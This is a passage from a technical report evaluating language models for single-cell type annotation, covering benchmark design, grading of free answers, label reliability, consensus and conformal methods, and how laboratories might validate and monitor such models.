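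| GPT-4o-mini | 25.8 | 23.3 |
| Direct-answer Llama | 64.1 | 10.7 |

Cell-o1 scored almost 4 points higher than o1 with the list, but more than 10 points lower without it. It did no better than GPT-4o, which had no training on the task.

The three models trained on CellPuzzles lost the most accuracy, partly because all their training prompts included a list. Without one, their answers often broke the required format. Only 28% of the Llama model's answers were valid, compared with 68% for the Qwen model and 92% for Cell-o1. If invalid answers scored zero, each model correctly labeled about 37% of the cells in its valid answers, by this report's calculation. That is below o1's 44%, and the valid answers may have come from easier batches.

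Without the list, no model labeled every cell in any batch correctly. Low accuracy on individual cells is enough to explain this result, which Fang and colleagues interpret as a lack of consistent reasoning across cells. If o1 labels 44% of cells correctly and its errors are independent, it should get about one eleven-cell batch in 8,000 entirely right, and the test had only 1,095 batches.

### How to grade a free answer

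A model that names cell types in its own words might write "T lymphocyte" where the database has "CD4-positive, alpha-beta T cell". Fang and colleagues used MedCPT, a model trained on records of PubMed searches, to measure how similar in meaning each answer was to the database's name, and counted any answer with a similarity above 0.8 as correct.

They acknowledge that this rule can count a wrong answer as right if its name is similar, and a right answer as wrong if it is worded differently. For example, "CD8-positive, alpha-beta T cell" and its CD4 counterpart are different cell types, but their names differ by one character. The scores from the test with candidate lists suggest that wrong answers often score close to the cut-off. Cell-o1's labels had an average similarity of 0.92 to the right ones, and 68% of them were correct. If identical names score 1, its wrong labels must have averaged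 about 0.74. A slightly different cut-off could therefore change the accuracies, and perhaps the ranking of the models.

In *SC-Arena*, Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) instead had a language model grade each answer from 0 to 5, then converted the grades to a 0–100 scale. The grader received the correct label and its position in the Cell Ontology, a standard hierarchy of cell types, so it could give partial credit for a closely related cell type. On 608 cells, Cell-o1 scored 34.1, GPT-4o 36.3 and DeepSeek-R1 40.8. A small version of Cell2Sentence trained to predict cell types scored highest, at 47.3.

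Cell-o1 again scored about the same as GPT-4o, despite the very different grading, but Qwen2.5-7B, Cell-o1's base model, scored only 12.6. Cell-o1's training apparently helped it name cells even without a list, though some of the 608 cells may have been in its training data, since both sets come from CELLxGENE.

Zhao and colleagues checked the grader by comparing its grades with how close each answer was to the correct label in the ontology. The rank correlation was 0.62, which is reasonable agreement, but the check isn't independent because the grader was given the ontology. Having a panel of biologists grade the same answers would be a better check.

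The largest test of free naming is *AICellType* (Cheng, Fang and colleagues, 2026), which ran 79 language models on 1,130 datasets. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, came first with a weighted accuracy of 76%. Ray (2026) explains in a letter about the paper, *Reflections on the use of LLMs for cell annotation*, that a full match scored 1, a partial match 0.5 and a mismatch 0. If the 76% is an average of these scores, the share of fully correct labels could be anywhere from 52% to 76%. At 52%, the remaining 48% would all be partial matches. Ray objects that a partial match between two immune cell types may hide a difference that matters for cancer treatment.

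### How much a good list is worth

Yang and colleagues designed their method, MAT-Cell, to work with or without a list. Without one, a language model proposes plausible cell types and the marker genes each should express. Five agents (copies of a model with different instructions) then compare those expectations with the observed genes and challenge each other's answers for up to three rounds. If their answers still differ, another agent decides.

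On five datasets without candidate lists, MAT-Cell with the open model Qwen3-30B scored 75.5% on average. The best score from ordinary step-by-step prompting was 64.2%, by Gemini 2.5 Pro. But a stronger model, Gemini 3, proposed the cell types in that version of MAT-Cell. When Qwen3-30B proposed its own, the average dropped to 59.3%, so Gemini 3's proposals added about 16 points. Without them, MAT-Cell's debate raised Qwen3-30B's average only half a point above the 58.8% it got from step-by-step prompting.

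Yang and colleagues conclude that when a model isn't given a list of candidate cell types, its accuracy depends first on whether the correct type is among its proposals. CellPuzzles removes that difficulty completely by supplying a list that includes the correct type.

When Yang and colleagues did supply the labels, MAT-Cell with Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly labeled 81.4% of human cells from their differentially expressed genes. Comparing this with the 75.5% would be misleading, because the test with supplied labels required an exact match, while the test without them gave half credit for near misses and used different data. The test without labels also had very few clusters in some datasets. The blood dataset appears to have only eight, so half credit on one cluster changes its score by about 6 points.

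### Missing types and whole clusters

Candidate lists in real use are less reliable than the ones in CellPuzzles. A list made from an atlas of healthy tissue may lack a cell type that appears only in disease, and it will usually include types absent from the sample.

Some annotation programs can at least flag cells that don't resemble anything in their reference data. *Artificial Intelligence Revolution in Transcriptomics*, a review, gives Cell BLAST as an example.

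A tester could make CellPuzzles more realistic by adding wrong labels to each list. With twelve labels for eight cells, a model that has placed seven cells would still have five labels to choose from for the last one. The tester could also delete a correct label from some lists and allow the answer "none of these". The results should then show separately how often the model forced an unfamiliar cell type into a known category and how often it wrongly rejected a familiar one. Both rates are needed because a model could get a perfect score on the first by always answering "none of these".

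Offering more labels than cells would also remove a kind of error that the benchmark creates. Fang and colleagues reviewed the models' reasoning and described "forced assignment" errors, in which a model reasons correctly but gives a leftover label to the wrong cell because it has to use every label. These errors would not occur for users who do not require a one-to-one match between labels and cells.

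CellPuzzles is harder than real use in one respect, because the model sees only one cell from each cluster, while an expert can examine the whole cluster. If sequencing detects a marker gene in only 30% of T cells, the marker will go undetected in a single T cell 70% of the time, but it will be detected in about 60 cells of a 200-cell cluster. An expert can also use the genes that distinguish the cluster from others, which in Yang and colleagues' tests were far better evidence than the most abundant genes. A model that does badly on CellPuzzles may therefore do well on clusters.

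However, one wrong cluster label can affect thousands of cells, and a cluster may mix cell types or contain only part of one. If a program splits the macrophages into three clusters, all three need the same label, which CellPuzzles does not allow.

Tests on clusters can also use part of the answer in their setup. *Benchmarking cell type annotation in spatial transcriptomics* gave GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the top ten marker genes of each cluster and let them name the cell types freely. The models recovered the broad families of cells, but the researchers had chosen the clustering to roughly match the number of known cell types, which a laboratory with new samples doesn't know.

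### When the answer key is an expert's opinion

The labels in the database are judgements. *CellTypeAI* calls expert annotation of clusters the current gold standard, but Ye, Xiang and colleagues (2024) warn that both experts and automated methods can be biased, especially about new or rare cell types. A new disease is also most likely to differ from familiar data in its rare cell types and altered cells.

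A candidate list can hide mistakes in the answer key. Suppose the original researchers labeled a natural killer cell "CD8 T cell", and the batch has no other cell of either type. The list then includes "CD8 T cell" but not "natural killer cell". A good model will probably choose the wrong label by elimination, and the test will count it as correct. Without the list, the same model would answer "natural killer cell", and the test would count that correct answer as wrong.

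Errors in the reference labels therefore matter more when models name cells freely. If 5% of those labels were wrong at random, a perfect annotator would score 95% on individual cells but would be marked correct on all eight cells in only about 66% of eight-cell batches.

Several experts would have to label the same cells independently to show how far the labels can be trusted. Their rate of agreement would also help interpret the models' scores. If two experts agree on 85% of cells, a model that matches one of them on 82% is almost as close to that expert as the other expert is. If the experts agree on 98%, a model with the same score could still improve a lot.

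No such figure appears to exist for CellPuzzles. Fang and colleagues had two experts independently judge the models' reasoning on 100 batches, but they don't report how often the two agreed. Even that rate would have measured agreement about the models' answers, which is easier to reach than agreement on labels chosen from scratch.

Even if experts agree closely, their labels could be wrong, since they may rely on the same textbooks and markers. For some cell types, a laboratory can check the labels another way, such as by measuring the proteins on the cell's surface.

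### Sending doubtful batches to an expert

A model that makes mistakes can still save work if users can tell which answers are doubtful. The most relevant evidence is how much scOPD's eight answers to each batch disagree. In the tests by Yu and colleagues, Qwen3-8B got 60.5% of batches entirely right when all eight answers agreed, but 5.2% when the other answers differed from the chosen one on more than 15% of cells on average.

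A laboratory could use disagreement among the model's answers to decide which batches an expert should label, because when the answers disagree widely, the chosen one almost certainly contains a mistake. Comparing the answers also shows which cells they label differently. The method needs no answer key, so it works on new samples, but producing eight answers costs roughly eight times as much as producing one.

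Batches with unanimous answers still aren't safe to accept, because 39.5% of them contained at least one error. A laboratory with 40 unanimous batches could expect about 24 to be entirely right and 16 to contain mistakes.

Those mistakes are probably small. In unanimous batches, 89.9% of the cells were labeled correctly, so a failed unanimous batch has about 26% of its cells mislabeled on average. That is close to one swapped pair in a batch of eight cells. An expert reviewing unanimous batches should therefore check pairs of closely related cell types first.

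Unanimous answers can be wrong because all eight come from the same model. If the model were unsure between two arrangements and chose at random, with a 70% chance of being right each time, all eight answers would be right in 5.8% of batches and wrong in fewer than 0.01%. Nearly every unanimous batch would then be correct. In fact, only 60.5% of unanimous batches were correct, so the model often makes the same mistake all eight times.

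Yang and colleagues assume the opposite in a proof about MAT-Cell, that the agents' errors are independent. Under this assumption, the chance of every agent accepting a false claim shrinks exponentially as the number of agents grows. They give the agents different roles to make independence more plausible, but agents built on the same model are still likely to make the same errors.

In their own tests, agreement after the debate was only a weak sign of accuracy. The agents agreed on 177 of 200 batches of human cells and labeled 73% of the cells in those batches correctly, compared with 68% in the other 23. The debate may have made agreement less informative, since it raised the agents' average rate of full agreement from 76% to 91%. Answers collected before the agents see each other's arguments may be a better guide to which batches need an expert.

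Another option is to compare different models, which may make different mistakes. The tool mLLMCelltype combines several language models' answers into a consensus, which "substantially improves" accuracy, according to the title of the 2026 paper behind it. Models trained on much of the same literature can still share errors, so a tester should measure how often all of them are wrong on the same case.

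Yu and colleagues don't report how many batches were in each group, so readers can't calculate how much expert time the method would save. They also don't say whether the groups include the unseen diseases. The unanimous batches might be less accurate on a new disease, and the user would have no warning, much as several annotation tools still assigned high confidence to their labels for the altered monocytes in COVID-19 patients.

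### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a model's confidence into a set of possible labels with a guaranteed error rate. Corbetta and colleagues, for example, apply it to cell type annotation. A tester who wants the set to include the right label at least 90% of the time would follow these steps:

1. Take some labeled cells that the model did not train on, say 99, and record the probability that the model gives to the correct label of each.
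2. Sort these probabilities from highest to lowest and take the 90th. Suppose it is 0.15.
3. For each new cell, keep every label to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.15.

If the model gives a new cell 0.55 for "CD4 T cell", 0.30 for "CD8 T cell" and 0.10 for "natural killer cell", the set contains the first two. A laboratory could accept sets with one label and send the rest to an expert. But the 90% guarantee applies to all the sets together, so the single-label sets could be right less than 90% of the time.

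The guarantee holds even if the model is poor, because a poor model produces larger sets. But it requires the new cells to be exchangeable with the 99 labeled ones, meaning the two groups could be mixed without changing the statistics. A new disease breaks this condition. If altered gene expression pushes the correct label's probability below 0.15 for a quarter of the cells, the sets will include the correct label only 75% of the time, while the software still reports 90%.

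The best remedy is to repeat the first two steps with labeled cells from the new disease, preferably from several donors. If only the inputs have changed, a tester can instead give more weight to the older cells that most resemble the new ones. This weighting fails if the labels have changed meaning, and no correction helps if the right label isn't among the options.

### From one new dataset to the next

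A good score on one new dataset is weak evidence of a good score on another. In Yang and colleagues' tests without candidate lists, o1 with scPilot scored 79.2% on blood and 11.5% on brain. The ranking of methods also changed between tissues. CellMarker 2.0, which relies on a database of marker genes, scored higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro on the retina (63.2% to 49.5%) but lower on the heart (26.7% to 64.0%). Even scTab, an annotation model trained on more than 22 million cells, had F1 scores that ranged from 0.44 to 0.82 across 15 organs.

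Cell-o1's scores also vary widely between test sets. It labeled 82% of cells correctly on the four unseen diseases, but at most 43% on Yang and colleagues' human cells, even with the labels supplied. The most common types in that set are brain cells, whereas most of Cell-o1's training batches came from patients with lung disease. The gene lists also differed, so the change of tissue may not explain the whole drop.

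Average accuracy doesn't show how much a model's scores vary between datasets. MAT-Cell's best version scored 80.0%, 81.1%, 63.2%, 71.9% and 81.3% on the five datasets. The 95% interval for its average accuracy is about 66% to 85%, but the interval for its score on a single new dataset, which matters more to a user, is about 51% to 99%. Both intervals were calculated for this report as if the five datasets were a random sample, which they are not.

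Medical researchers have long faced the same problem with models that predict a patient's risk of illness or death. They test these models on patients from another hospital, country or period, which is called external validation. Van Calster and colleagues (2023) argue in *There Is No Such Thing as a Validated Prediction Model* that these tests can only provide evidence that a model works in particular settings. No amount of testing can validate a model permanently, because patients and measurements differ between places and change over time.

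Similarly, a cell annotation model that works on lupus samples from one hospital may fail on samples from another because that hospital prepares the cells differently. Even success on both would be little evidence that the model works on psoriasis samples.

### The case for held-out tests

Despite these limits, a test on held-out diseases is the best evidence available before a laboratory uses a model on a new disease. A score on diseases seen in training can't reveal failures that appear only on unfamiliar data. The model can also give a convincing explanation for a wrong label, and its confidence may stay high when the data change. A held-out test checks its answers against labels chosen independently of the model.

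A good result only means that the model has passed an easier version of the task, so a bad result is often more informative. If a model can't match eight cells to eight supplied labels, it is unlikely to label the same cells well without them. The exception is a model that fails because the gene lists leave out the evidence it needs, as GPT-4.1 seemed to in Yang and colleagues' tests.

A held-out test is also a reasonable way to choose which models to try, as long as the test resembles the intended use. A laboratory with a reliable list of cell types might prefer Cell-o1 to o1 based on the CellPuzzles results. Without such a list, it should prefer o1 or, more likely, a newer model it has tested itself.

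### Checking a model before and after use

Before relying on a model, a laboratory should test it on a small sample of its own data. An expert could label 100 cells or clusters from as many donors as possible, without seeing the model's answers, which can sway the expert's judgement. If the model agrees with the expert on 80 of them, the 95% interval for its accuracy is about 71% to 87%. A sample of this size is too small to separate two similar models, but it would easily reveal a drop from 80% to 40%. The interval should be wider if each donor contributes several samples.

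The laboratory should test the same model and settings it plans to use. Ray points out that many hospitals can't send patient data to an outside company, so the model with the best published score may not be an option. Companies can also update a closed model without disclosing what changed. Rerunning the model on a fixed set of labeled batches after every update would show whether its accuracy has changed.

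Once the model is in use, an expert should regularly check a random sample of its labels, including some it gave with high confidence. If the expert reviews only the doubtful batches, mistakes that the model makes every time will go unnoticed.

Suppose a laboratory expects 10% of its accepted labels to be wrong and checks 50 of them each month, all from different donors. It would expect to find five errors. At that rate, it would find eleven or more only about 1% of the time, so eleven errors would be a good reason to stop and investigate. If the true error rate had risen to 25%, a single month's check would have about a 74% chance of reaching that threshold.

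The laboratory can track some warning signs without an expert, including how often repeated answers disagree, how often the model gives an invalid answer, and whether the proportions of cell types change suddenly. It can also check whether cells labeled as B cells still express the usual B-cell markers. Any of these changes could reflect real biology, such as immune cells moving into inflamed tissue, so a change is a reason to look at the cells, not proof that the model has failed. A new disease, tissue, sequencing machine or protocol requires another labeled sample even if none of these signs has changed.
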